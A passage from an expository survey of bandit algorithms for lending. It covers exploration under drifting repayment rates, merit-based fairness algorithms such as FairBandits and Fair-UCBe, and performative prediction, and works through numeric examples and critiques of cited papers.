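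*DAL* (2025), an earlier version of the 2026 framework, checks for changes in the rewards, whereas MASTER checks whether its regret bounds still hold. Detectors like DAL need less time than MASTER, but they still need a lot of data. *NCCL-BOT* (2026), a study of bandits that tune communication between graphics processors, notes that one well-known method needs several hundred to over a thousand outcomes per option to detect changes as large as those in the study's tests. A lender that makes five exploratory loans a month to minority applicants would take more than eight years to collect 500 outcomes.

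A system can also reduce exploration by exploring only when its predictions start to fail. *PEARL* (2026) tracks its prediction errors for each user and explores more for users whose behaviour it has begun to predict badly. If a fraction of users reverse their preferences, the regret of a policy that does not adapt grows in proportion to time, while each reversal adds a limited amount to PEARL's regret. This method works when every decision produces feedback. A lender cannot see its prediction errors for applicants it refuses, so it would not explore more if those applicants became more able to repay.

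### When every applicant is different

The methods so far compare a fixed list of options, but a lender needs a contextual bandit, which uses each applicant's features. Earlier methods based on upper confidence bounds had regret of order T^(3/4) · P^(1/4), where P is the total movement of the weights that link features to rewards.

Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, reduce the regret bound to T^(2/3) · P^(1/3), which matches the known lower bound except for logarithmic factors. They divide time into blocks of n rounds and treat the weights as fixed within each block. Drift within a block then becomes model error, which existing bandit algorithms can handle. Relearning in every block adds about T/√n to the total regret, and drift within blocks adds about nP. The best block length, n = (T/P)^(2/3), balances these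 two terms.

With T = 10,000 and P = 1, the new bound is 464 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. However, the user has to know P. An extra layer of learning can remove this requirement, but in earlier work that layer added a term of order T^(3/4), which is another 1,000 here. The result is a theorem and was not tested on data.

These results are about concept drift. Under pure covariate shift, old outcomes remain valid evidence about each type of applicant, and a restart would discard them needlessly. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) shows that a contextual algorithm can keep a regret guarantee without discarding old data if the mix of contexts shifts by at most a bounded factor. A lender whose applicant pool changes should therefore find out which kind of drift it has before shortening its window.

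### Faster drift makes accuracy more expensive

Besbes and colleagues argue that drift calls for more exploration, since a decision-maker that discards old data needs new data to replace them. The error formula for a small group shows how much more. Suppose the lender guarantees each minority applicant a chance q of a loan, which is an exploration floor. If the group makes up a share p of applicants and its repayment rate drifts by d per application, the lowest typical error is

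(√3/2) · (2s²d / (pq))^(1/3).

With the values used earlier (s² = 0.16, p = 0.1, and drift of one point a month), a floor of 5% gives an error of 7.5 points. As before, halving that error takes eight times as many outcomes, so the floor has to rise to 40%.

If drift doubles to two points a month and the floor stays at 5%, the error rises to 9.4 points. Doubling the floor to 10% brings the error back to 7.5 points. The best window then contains 43 outcomes, as before, but collecting them takes half the time.

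According to the formula, a system facing eight times the drift must explore eight times as much to hold the error steady. Rexp3 only doubles its exploration when V rises eightfold. Rexp3 is designed to limit total regret, so it allows larger errors when accuracy requires more exploration. Shaarad and Dukkipati's fair algorithm, described in a later section, also explores more as drift increases.

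### Information that expires

The formula shows what it takes to be accurate, but not whether accuracy is worth it. In *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022) argue that fast change can make exploration wasteful, because what the decision-maker learns is soon out of date. They use the term "information durability" for how long an observation stays useful.

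The main example has two coins, and each toss that lands heads pays a dollar. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, and in each round there is a 99% chance that someone secretly replaces it with a new coin chosen the same way. One toss reveals which way the second coin always lands, but that coin will almost certainly be gone by the next round. The best policy is to toss the first coin every time, which earns an average of 99 cents a round.

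Thompson sampling, the bandit algorithm from Bai and colleagues' study of stereotypes, does badly here. It often draws a value of 100% for the second coin, so it chooses that coin at least 49.5% of the time and earns at most 75 cents. If there are many such coins and only 1% of replacements are good, it earns at most two cents. Versions that use windows, discounts or change detection make the same kind of mistake, because they improve the estimates without accounting for how long the information will last.

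Predictive sampling instead draws a plausible sequence of future rewards, works out what each option would be worth now if that future were true, and picks the best. When the second coin changes almost every round, future tosses give little information about the present coin, so its estimated value stays between about 25 and 75 cents and the algorithm never picks it. When the world doesn't change, predictive sampling behaves exactly like Thompson sampling. It did better than other methods in simulations, but it requires a model of how rewards change, which a lender may not have.

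Whether exploration pays depends on how good the known option is and how long a discovery lasts. Let the known coin pay c on average, and let r be the chance per round that the other coin is replaced. Suppose a player tosses the uncertain coin once and keeps tossing it for as long as it lands heads. Compared with staying on the known coin, the average gain is

(1 − c)/r − c.

This is positive only if r is less than (1 − c)/c. If the known coin pays 99 cents, exploring is worthwhile only when r is below about 1%, but if the coin pays 60 cents, the limit rises to about 67%. A decision-maker with a nearly perfect option is therefore justified in trying another only if what it learns will stay accurate for a long time.

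### When each argument holds

The same reasoning applies to lending. Suppose a group's repayment rate alternates between 65% and 75%, so that each loan loses 0.05 on average in bad spells and gains 0.05 in good ones. Each spell lasts for m applications from the group. The lender needs about 180 outcomes to recognise a ten-point change at three standard errors. It accepts everyone in the group once it recognises a good spell, and only a share q once it recognises a bad one. Compared with refusing the group altogether, one bad spell and one good spell bring

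0.05 · [m − q(m − 180) − 180/q].

The second term is the cost of test loans in bad times. The third is the part of each good spell that passes before the lender notices that times are good. The best share to test is √(180/(m − 180)).

| Length of each spell | At 100 applications a month | Best share to test | Gain per 1,000 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,760 applications | 58 months | 18% | 16.3 |
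| 1,440 applications | 14 months | 38% | 8.5 |
| 720 applications | 7 months | 58% | 3.3 |
| 360 applications | under 4 months | no benefit | 0 |

A lender that always knew the current rate would gain 25 per 1,000 applications. From the first row to the third, change speeds up and the lender should test more, as Besbes and colleagues argue, but it gains less from testing. Once spells shorten to 360 applications, testing has no value because the lender recognises each change too late to profit from it. Liu and colleagues describe this situation.

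Exploration also pays less when good spells are rare. If they last 720 applications and bad spells last more than 900, no testing rate makes money. These figures assume that the lender knows both repayment rates and never has a false alarm. They also count only the lender's profit, not the benefit to creditworthy applicants who get loans.

Experiments with hidden states fit this pattern. In *Adaptive Exploration for Latent-State Bandits* (2026), rewards depend on a state that the algorithm cannot see. When the state had a 95% chance of persisting from one round to the next, exploring adaptively instead of on a fixed schedule reduced regret from 162 to 103 for an algorithm that tests options at random, and from 377 to 238 for one that tests them in sequence. When that chance was 50%, the sequential algorithm gained almost nothing from adapting. The state changed partway through about half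 of its test sequences, so those sequences mixed results from different states.

The two arguments also start from different assumptions. Besbes and colleagues protect against the worst case within a budget of change, while Liu and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows the process behind the change. A lender that knows only that rates move by about a point a month is closer to the situation Besbes and colleagues describe. At that speed, a group at 65% would take ten months to reach 75%, so test loan results stay useful for some time.

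### Can exploration stop?

Advice to stop exploring once there is enough data assumes that the world doesn't change. If repayment rates drift, evidence that a group falls below the threshold eventually goes out of date. Suppose the threshold is 70%, a group's estimated repayment rate is 50% with a standard error of three points, and the rate can rise by at most one point a month. The true rate is unlikely to be more than two standard errors above the estimate, which is 56%, so it is unlikely to reach 70% for 14 months. The lender can stop exploring for about that long, but then it has to start again.

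The shelf life is much shorter near the threshold. The optimistic lender stopped after 350 loans because the top of its interval had just fallen below 70%. With drift of a point a month, the rate could be back above the threshold within weeks, so this lender can safely stop only briefly. It most needs to keep exploring the groups it only narrowly rejects.

*NCCL-BOT* shows how much a system can lose if it permanently stops exploring. In a 100-round test in which good and bad options abruptly swapped, a policy that had committed to its early favourite chose the best option in only 1.2% of rounds after the swap. It lost 50.9%, compared with 6.6% for an ordinary UCB rule and 5.9% for one that also discounted old data. Over such a short period, continuing to explore mattered far more than discounting. Discounting becomes more important over longer periods because old data accumulate, as the simulation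 with 10,000 rounds showed.

*PEARL* proves that no fixed exploration rate is best both for a stable population and for one in which some people change. A rate that falls during stable periods and rises again when the evidence gets old works better, provided it never falls to zero permanently.

Komiyama and Noda's hybrid subsidy ends once uncertainty about a group is small enough. A government could adapt it to drift by having firms measure that uncertainty from a window of recent hires. The uncertainty would then grow again whenever firms stopped hiring from the group, and the subsidy would resume. Total spending would no longer be nearly finite, because every year of drift would bring new costs.

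## Which algorithms explore, follow drift and keep a fairness guarantee?

The algorithms described so far for changing conditions limit regret, but they don't restrict whom a lender may favour while it learns. Adding a fairness rule slows learning, and drift slows it further.

### Favouring nobody without evidence

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, introduced merit-based fairness. In their model, a lender has one loan to make in each round and chooses among k applicants, one from each of k populations. Write πₜ(i) for the chance that the lender picks option i in round t, and μₜ(i) for that option's expected reward. The lender's algorithm is δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every pair of options in every round:

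πₜ(i) > πₜ(j) only if μₜ(i) > μₜ(j).

Under this rule, a population that repays less often may still get fewer loans. The rule only forbids giving a weaker applicant a higher chance of a loan than a stronger one, and it applies from the first round.

A lender that knew every option's expected reward could satisfy the rule by always picking the best one. While the lender is still learning, the option that looks best may not be, so FairBandits, the algorithm Joseph and colleagues propose, treats options alike until their confidence intervals no longer overlap.

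Suppose options A, B and C have estimated repayment rates of 75%, 67% and 59%, and each interval extends five points either way. An upper-confidence-bound rule would pick A. FairBandits starts with A, adds B because B's interval (62–72%) overlaps A's (70–80%), and adds C because C's interval (54–64%) overlaps B's. Each option gets a one-third chance. The lender is confident that A is better than C but cannot favour A over C, because B might be as good as A and so must get at least the same chance as A, and C might be as good as B and so must get at least the same chance as B. If the estimates are right, the lender can expect 0.08 fewer repayments per loan than if it always picked A. When further outcomes narrow C's interval to 57–61%, it no longer overlaps B's, so C drops out and A and B each get a one-half chance.

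Long chains can take many rounds to break. A chain of k options can stay linked until each interval is only about 1/k wide, which takes about k² outcomes per option. Because the options share the rounds equally, this takes about k³ rounds in total. Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, whereas an algorithm without the fairness rule needs only about k rounds to start doing better than a constant loss per round. With ten options, and ignoring constants, that is 1,000 rounds compared with 10.

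When applicants differ, the number of rounds a fair algorithm needs depends on how their data relate to repayment. If the relationship is linear, that number grows moderately with the number of features. If people repay only when they meet every condition on some unknown list, such as having a degree and no past default, it may grow exponentially.

### Adding drift

FairBandits collects no further outcomes from an option that has dropped out of the chain. Shaarad and Dukkipati show the effect of this under drift, using two options over a million rounds. One option's expected reward fell steadily from 0.95 while the other's rose from 0.05, and the second option became the better one after 450,000 rounds. FairBandits dropped the weaker option early and collected no more outcomes from it until much later, when the leader's estimate had fallen far enough for the intervals to overlap again. Soon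 afterwards it dropped the former leader and stopped collecting outcomes from that option instead. Its fairness guarantee no longer held, because it was comparing a current estimate with an old one.

Their own algorithm, Fair-UCBe, takes four steps in each round t of a total of T:

1. It averages only the latest t^α/k outcomes of each option, where α is a setting between 0 and 1.
2. It puts an interval around each average, wide enough to allow for noise and for drift since those outcomes.
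3. It chains overlapping intervals, starting from the option whose interval reaches highest.
4. With probability T^(−α/2) it picks at random from all the options. Otherwise it picks at random from the chain.

The exploration in step 4 respects the fairness rule because no option outside the chain is more likely to be chosen than one inside it. Every option is also explored with probability at least T^(−α/2)/k.

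The user of Fair-UCBe has to know how fast conditions can change. The algorithm assumes that every expected reward changes by less than T^(−κ) per round, and the proof requires α to be below about κ/2. Faster drift means a smaller κ and so a smaller α, which shortens the algorithm's memory and makes it explore more. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret is at most of order k^(3/2) · T^(1−α/2). As drift disappears, α can approach 1 and this bound approaches that of FairBandits.

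This bound is below T, the largest possible regret, only if T exceeds about k^(3/α). With two options, that threshold is about 180 rounds when α is 0.4 and over a billion when α is 0.1. With ten options and α at 0.4, it is about 32 million.

The table applies the formulas in the proof to two options and a million rounds.

| α | Fastest drift allowed | Share of rounds spent exploring | Probability that fairness holds | Interval around each estimate at the end |
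|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.002 points over the whole period | 0.4% | at least 99% | ±3 points |
| 0.4 | one point in 9,000 rounds | 6.3% | at least 87% | ±39 points |
| 0.1 | 0.45 points per round | 50% | no guarantee | the whole range |

With α at 0.4, two options must differ by nearly 80 points before the algorithm may favour one of them. The intervals are useful only when there is almost no drift.

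Suppose a lender makes 500 loans a month to two groups whose repayment rates can drift by a percentage point a month. For the guarantee to cover a million loans, or about 167 years of lending, the lender must set α just below 0.3 and use about 13% of its loans to explore. The two groups' intervals would always overlap, so the lender would in effect choose between the groups with equal probability the whole time. This satisfies the fairness rule, but the lender gains nothing from what it learns. Narrower intervals might work well in practice, but the proof would not cover them.

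The experiments are inconclusive. In a simulation with ten options and ten million rounds, regret stayed below the theoretical bound, but any algorithm's regret would have, because the bound is larger than ten million with ten options and α at 0.4.

Fair-UCBe's guarantee also applies to options rather than groups of people. If each option is a population, the rule compares the populations' average chances of repayment and treats everyone within a population as interchangeable. If the options are loan products, the guarantee does not cover borrowers. The rule does not limit disparities in acceptance rates or equality of opportunity in either case.

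Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection*, sort options into groups, such as applications from women and from men. They point out that drawing a group at random and then picking its best applicant can cause regret to grow in proportion to the number of rounds, because the best applicants may keep turning up in the other group. Their algorithm assumes that the two groups are equally good on average and that the rewards the lender sees are biased for one of them, so it estimates that bias and removes it. If the groups' true repayment rates drifted apart, the algorithm would treat the difference as bias and remove that too. It would also detect later changes more slowly, because it explores with probability t^(−1/3) in round t, which is 10% in round 1,000 and 1% in round 1,000,000.

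### Exploring just below the threshold

Picking at random among all refused applicants means lending to some who are very unlikely to repay. Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2021), in *Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration*, limit how far below the threshold a lender can approve applicants. A later extension, *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025), describes the method as a bounded version of epsilon-greedy, for cases where mistakes cost more the further an applicant is from the threshold.

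Each applicant has a single score. For each group, the lender estimates how scores are distributed among people who would repay and among people who would default, and sets the threshold θ that should produce the fewest errors. It accepts everyone who scores θ or more, accepts applicants between a lower bound LB and θ with probability ε, and refuses everyone below LB.

The bound depends on a reference point ω in the estimated scores of defaulters, such as their median. If F(x) is the estimated share of defaulters who score x or less, LB satisfies

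F(ω) − F(LB) = F(θ) − F(ω),

which puts as many estimated defaulters between LB and ω as between ω and θ. Suppose defaulters' scores follow a bell curve centred on 550 with a standard deviation of 60, and θ is 600. With the median as the reference point, LB is 500. Using the 60th percentile instead raises LB to about 535, and the 70th raises it to about 566.

After each batch of loans, the lender moves ω to the median score of the defaulters it has seen between LB and θ. If defaulters' scores really centre on 570, more than half of those it sees will score above 550, so ω moves up. If the threshold is still 600 when ω reaches 570, LB will have risen to 540. But the lender also recalculates the threshold, and a higher threshold lowers LB. The lender reduces ε, the chance of exploring, either on a fixed schedule or as its errors get closer to what it expects.

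Yang and colleagues prove that a lender that never explores ends up overestimating the scores of both repayers and defaulters, because it sees only people above the threshold. With bounded exploration, the estimates converge to the truth if each score distribution has a single peak and only one unknown parameter, and if the exploration rate ε never reaches zero.

In simulations, bounded exploration corrected the estimates more slowly than unlimited random exploration and made more wrong decisions in total. But its total was lower when Yang and colleagues gave each mistake a weight that grew exponentially with the applicant's distance from the threshold. The bounded method therefore suits a lender only if loans to applicants far below the threshold are much more costly than loans to those just below it.

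Tests on real data again showed the problem of small groups. With FICO credit scores, the method corrected the estimates for both racial groups. With census data on income, it failed for non-white people with high incomes, of whom the data set had only 1,080. The estimate for this group improved at first but was still wrong when the data ran out, and it became accurate only after the researchers added synthetic records.

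A fairness rule can slow this correction for the people it is meant to help. To achieve equality of opportunity, a lender may have to lower the threshold for a disadvantaged group. If it lowers the threshold from 600 to 580 while ω stays at 550, LB rises from 500 to 520 and the exploration range shrinks from 100 points to 60. Yang and colleagues prove that estimates improve more slowly for a group whose threshold is lowered in this way. The fairness rule covers only the threshold, so the exploratory loans may still go disproportionately to one group.

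In these experiments, the initial records are biased but the population does not change. For example, Yang and colleagues treat a past rise in average credit scores as an error in old data that the algorithm can correct. They do not show that the algorithm can track scores that keep changing, and it would miss any change that affected only people below LB.

### Five methods in one simulation

Lee and colleagues simulate a lender over ten quarters and compare five methods:

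- **No exploration.** The lender follows the model's predictions.
- **Random exploration.** It also lends to a random sample of applicants in an uncertain zone, between clear acceptance and clear rejection.
- **Weighted exploration.** Applicants in that zone with a higher predicted chance of repaying are more likely to be in the sample.
- **Uncertainty-aware exploration.** The lender samples only applicants whose confidence interval includes the threshold.
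- **Counterfactual utility.** There is no separate exploration. The lender trains its model to maximise a total that also assigns a value to each refusal.

The simulation generates 20,000 applicants and adds several types of bias, such as lower incomes for one group or repayment records that understate how often that group repays. The simulated lender sees every outcome in the first quarter, which gives it a better start than a real lender would have.

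The first four methods performed similarly in the main comparison. Counterfactual utility produced much smaller gaps between groups, with little or no loss of profit. But when Lee and colleagues tested a wider range of conditions, counterfactual utility was consistently the least profitable method. It also ranked worst for fairness when the recorded incomes were a biased measure of real incomes. Weighted exploration earned the most in nearly every condition.

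The formulas that generate the applicants do not depend on time or past lending, so these results cannot show whether any of the methods follows drift.

There is also a problem with the counterfactual method itself. Let g be the gain from a repaid loan, l the loss from a default, and y equal 1 if the applicant would repay. Lee and colleagues define the value of refusing someone as

(1 − y) · g − y · l,

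so refusing a defaulter counts in the lender's favour. But in the training formula, where p is the predicted chance of repayment, a refusal is worth

p · g − (1 − p) · l.

This rewards the lender for refusing people who would repay. With g at 0.3 and l at 0.7, refusing someone with an 80% chance of repaying should count as −0.50 under the definition, but counts as +0.10 in training.

If the predictions are accurate, the training formula gives granting and refusing a loan the same value. But the model can increase its total by predicting that the people it refuses would repay. Raising these predictions regardless of the evidence could narrow the gaps between groups and reduce profit, which would fit the results. The formula may be a misprint that is not in the simulation code. Reversing it would not be enough, though, because the model could then increase its total by predicting that everyone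 it refuses would default.

The original definition also values refusals oddly. It counts refusing a defaulter as a gain of g, although the lender has avoided a loss of l, and refusing a repayer as a loss of l, although the lender has missed a gain of only g. Granting a loan therefore scores better than refusing it whenever the chance of repayment is above 50%, whatever g and l are. With g at 0.3 and l at 0.7, the definition favours loans to people with a 50% to 70% chance of repayment, which lose money on average. The smaller gaps may come from how the method values refusals rather than from a better treatment of uncertainty.

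Two details of the set-up are also inconsistent. The list of settings gives eight rounds instead of ten quarters, and the formulas apply the biases to the group that the main text calls the majority. The group labels affect which group a gap appears to favour, but not the size of the gap.

### What the newest theory assumes

Most fairness guarantees published for bandits in 2026 still assume that the environment doesn't change. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, study platforms that choose which seller or video creator to show each visitor. They require merit-based fairness for every possible visitor in every round. They assume that visitors come from a fixed distribution and that each option's expected reward depends on the visitor's data in a fixed way. For linear rewards, they prove that fairness raises the best achievable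 regret over T rounds from order log T to order log² T. Ignoring constants, that is an increase from about 9 to 85 over 10,000 rounds.

Zhang and Wang also allow for tampering, such as a seller who buys good reviews. If the total distortion over all rounds is at most C, regret rises by about C. A small amount of tampering can cause unfair decisions throughout the period without changing the order of regret, so a platform that monitors only its rewards could miss the unfairness. Treating lasting drift as tampering does not preserve the guarantee, because a lasting ten-point fall in a repayment rate would add 0.1 to C in every round, and the bound on regret would grow in proportion to time.

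*Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires applicants with similar data to have similar chances of approval. The chance of a loan therefore has to rise gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping at a threshold, so applicants near the threshold always face a random decision. This randomness is a form of exploration and could help a lender detect drift near the threshold. But the regret guarantee assumes that the link between data and rewards never changes, and regret under the fairness rule is much higher when applicants have many features. Over 10,000 rounds, regret is on the order of 100 with up to three features, 464 with four and about 3,600 with ten.

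*Fairness-Aware Design for Contextual Experiments* (Gan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets an exploration floor by guaranteeing each treatment a minimum share of the people in every subgroup. Its algorithm also makes an extra random choice with probability 1/(2t²) in round t. This adds less than one choice on average over an experiment of any length, so under drift only the guaranteed shares would keep supplying outcomes for every treatment. The experiment ends once the algorithm identifies the best treatment for each subgroup with enough confidence, which makes sense only if the best treatments will stay the same.

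Their accuracy requirement also does little to protect small groups, because it weights each subgroup's chance of error by the subgroup's size. If the permitted error is 10%, an algorithm could choose the wrong treatment for a 10% minority every time, provided it was always right about everyone else.

Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, study fairness between rounds, which matters if each round affects a different person. They judge an algorithm by an average of its expected rewards that gives most weight to the worst rounds, so good results later cannot make up for a very bad decision early. For the strictest averages, they reduce the known bound on regret by a factor of about √k, where k is the number of options. With ten options, the new bound is roughly a third of the old one. They work in the standard k-option setting, without drift.

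Some papers do allow change, but in other parts of the problem:

- **Who arrives.** Das, Radji and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits for Efficient Experimentation*, let the mix of contexts drift and require each decision to earn more on average than an existing policy would. They can reduce the problem to one with a fixed mean reward, so it does not include concept drift. The requirement protects the decision-maker's reward, not equal treatment.
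- **What counts as fair.** *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (2025) lets fairness goals change over time and measures dynamic regret. But the algorithm balances these goals against reward, which is weaker than a guarantee that it will meet them in every round.
- **How much people benefit.** *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) considers choices that affect several people at once, such as a shared service, when the benefits can change. It measures fairness by the geometric mean of their benefits, which is low if anyone gets very little.

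The last of these also shows that drift can change which policy a fairness measure favours. Some earlier work multiplied people's benefits together instead of taking the geometric mean. When mean rewards are fixed, both measures favour the same policy. But suppose rewards drift, and one policy gives each of two people 0.9 in one round and 0.1 in the next, while another gives each of them 0.6 in both rounds. The sum of the products is higher for the first policy (0.82 against 0.72), while the sum of the geometric means is higher for the second (1.2 against 1.0). *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) uses the product and keeps the mean rewards fixed.

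Fair-UCBe is the only one of these algorithms that forces exploration, allows for changing rewards and has a merit-based guarantee, but that guarantee has little practical value at realistic rates of drift. The algorithm also assumes that its choices do not cause the drift. Valdrighi and colleagues note that classical bandit models share this assumption. In lending, it means that granting or refusing a loan does not affect who applies later or how likely they are to repay.

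## What if the decisions themselves change the population?

A lender that relaxes its standards for a disadvantaged group can leave that group worse off, because a default lowers a borrower's credit score. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when this happens over a single round of lending.

### A rule that harms the group it favours

In their main example, a repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score, a default removes 150, and a refusal changes nothing. If someone with score x repays with probability ρ(x), a loan changes that person's score on average by

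g(x) = 75 · ρ(x) − 150 · (1 − ρ(x)),

which is positive only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Let P(x) be the share of a group with score x, and π(x) the chance that such a person gets a loan. The group's average score then changes by

Δμ = Σₓ P(x) · π(x) · g(x).

The group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative.

Suppose 30 of the lender's 100 minority applicants have an 80% chance of repaying, 20 have a 68% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. On average, a loan raises scores by 30 points in the first group and 3 points in the second, and lowers them by 37.5 points in the third. The lender lends first to the applicants most likely to repay.

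| Minority applicants accepted | Change in the group's average score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +9.0 | improvement |
| 50% | +9.6 | improvement, the largest possible |
| 76% | about 0 | stagnation |
| 80% | −1.7 | decline |

With c at 0.7, the lender earns most by accepting 30% of the minority. Suppose that 80% of the 900 majority applicants have an 80% chance of repaying, that the rest have a 50% chance, and that the lender has enough money for every loan it wants to make. It would then accept 80% of the majority. Under demographic parity, it must use one acceptance rate for both groups. Lowering that rate from 80% to 79% would lose nine good majority loans, worth 0.9 in total, and avoid one bad minority loan, which costs 0.2. The lender therefore stays at 80%, and the minority's average score falls.

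If the minority made up 40% of the 1,000 applicants, the same cut would lose six good loans, worth a total of 0.6, and avoid four bad ones, which would cost a total of 0.8. The lender would therefore lower the common rate to 50%, where the minority gains most. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to a group at the majority's rate would lower its average score, demographic parity harms the group whenever it is a small enough part of the population.

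Equality of opportunity can do more harm than demographic parity. In this example, it would require the lender to accept 83% of the minority, and the group's average score would fall by 2.8 points. Liu and colleagues tested both rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. But when a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equality of opportunity had about the same effect as maximising profit. When the ratio was ten to one, neither rule did harm.

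In this model, a lender that only maximises profit cannot lower a group's average score if it needs a higher chance of repayment to break even than borrowers do. Here the lender breaks even at 70% and borrowers at 67%.

All of this assumes that the lender knows who will repay. Suppose the 50 applicants it rates at 50% would really repay 70% of the time. Accepting 80% of the minority would then raise the group's average score by about 12 points. Liu and colleagues find that fairness rules do good under a wider range of conditions when a lender underrates the disadvantaged group. But if the lender has never accepted applicants like these 50, its records look the same whether they would repay 50% or 70% of the time.

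They also propose maximizing the group's average score directly, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender would accept 50% of the minority and lose 0.4 in profit, compared with 6.4 under demographic parity. This approach requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers.

### When fairer lending pays off later

Feedback can also work in favour of a fairness rule. A loan to someone exactly at the 70% threshold earns nothing on average. But if repaying it raises that person's chance of repaying the next loan to 80%, the next loan earns 0.1 on average. The borrower has a 70% chance of repaying the first loan, and the lender can refuse the next application after a default, so the first loan is worth 0.07 more than its own average return.

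Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use this argument to show that giving fairness little or no weight can be a mistake even for the lender. They measure unfairness by the refusal rate of the worse-off group, so a lender cannot reduce it by refusing more of the other group. In their simulation, a default lowered a credit score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50. The table shows the smallest weight on fairness, on a scale from 0 to 1, that no higher weight beat. At any smaller weight, some fairer policy was at least as good for both sides once people's scores had changed, and better for at least one.

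| Points gained by repaying | Smallest weight worth choosing | Cut-off for Black applicants (655 without a fairness rule) |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

The result depends on how the lender measures unfairness. A lender that measures it by the gap between the groups can narrow that gap by refusing more white applicants as well as by lending to more Black applicants. In the simulation, the lender did both, and the losses from the refusals outweighed the gains from the additional lending.

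Whether more lending appears to help also depends on the lender's goal. Valdrighi and colleagues tried an extreme case in which repayment never raises a score. More lending made Black applicants less creditworthy, yet a lender that measured success by accuracy appeared to do better, because defaults had pushed people's scores so low that refusing them was more often correct. A lender that measured success by profit saw no such improvement.

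These results cover one round of change. D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues simulated longer periods in *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), using a set of simulation components from Google called *ML-fairness-gym*. Valdrighi and colleagues cite this paper, among others, for the finding that fairness in every round may not produce fairness over the whole period, and may even harm the disadvantaged group. One possible reason is that lending changes how many people in each group qualify. Equal monthly rates then may not add up to equal rates over a year, as seen with the long-term benefit rate.

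Decisions can also change how people behave. VentureBeat's *researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes a NeurIPS 2020 paper that contrasts a "leg-up" effect, where acceptance helps people become qualified, with a "lack of motivation" effect, where acceptance weakens their reason to try. The same fairness rule can narrow a gap if the leg-up effect is stronger and widen it if the lack of motivation effect is stronger. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate borrowers who stop applying after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fared. An exploration floor cannot reach these people because it guarantees a chance only to those who apply.

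### Retraining on a population that reacts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study what happens when a lender keeps retraining on a population that responds to its model. They call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they concern. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the population that results when the lender uses that model. Each retraining finds the model with the lowest average loss on the latest population:

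θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(X, Y; θ)], with (X, Y) drawn from D(θₜ).

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of prediction error. Whether this process settles depends on three numbers:

- ε is the furthest the population can move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance between two populations is the average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one into the other.
- β is the most that the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.
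- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The larger it is, the more clearly one model stands out as the best.

If two lenders start with different models, each retraining multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, the models converge to a single model that further retraining leaves unchanged. That model is stable, meaning it is the best one for the population it produces.

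For example, suppose a lender accepts everyone but charges less to people it rates highly, and cheaper loans are easier to repay. The actual repayment rate is 30% plus half the predicted rate. With squared error as the loss, β/γ is 1, so εβ/γ is 0.5. A lender that predicts 80% observes 70%. It retrains to predict 70% and observes 65%, then 62.5%, and so on towards 60%. If the actual rate were 12 points less than 1.2 times the prediction, 60% would still be stable, but a lender that started at 65% would observe 66%, then 67.2%, and would keep moving away from 60%.

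A stable model is not necessarily the best one. In the first version of the example, predicting 60% gives an average squared error of 0.24. Predicting 100% makes loans so cheap that 80% of people repay, and the error falls to 0.20. The prediction is 20 points too high, but it creates a population that is easier to predict. Retraining would immediately lower the prediction to 80%, because that is the repayment rate the data would show.

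*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that the best model's loss is never higher than a stable model's. A stable model can even be the worst of all, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which this happens whenever εβ/γ is between ½ and 1. Suppose the loss is θ²/2 − zθ, and the data respond so that z averages 0.8θ. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.8, so θ approaches zero, the stable model. But once the data have responded, a model's average loss is θ²/2 − 0.8θ² = −0.3θ², which is highest at θ = 0.

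Stability does not imply fairness either. Suppose that in the lending example the majority's repayment rate is 35% plus half the predicted repayment rate, while the minority's is 30% plus half the prediction. Retraining settles at 70% for the majority and 60% for the minority. Both predictions are correct, but feedback has doubled a five-point difference in circumstances to a ten-point gap in repayment.

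### Retraining without the missing outcomes

These results require observing everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how badly retraining can fail when the lender sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. In the paper's example, 90% of applicants have x = −1, 10% have x = 1, and all of them would repay. The model has one parameter, θ, between 0 and a limit B. It predicts a repayment chance of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), and the lender accepts anyone with a prediction of at least 50%.

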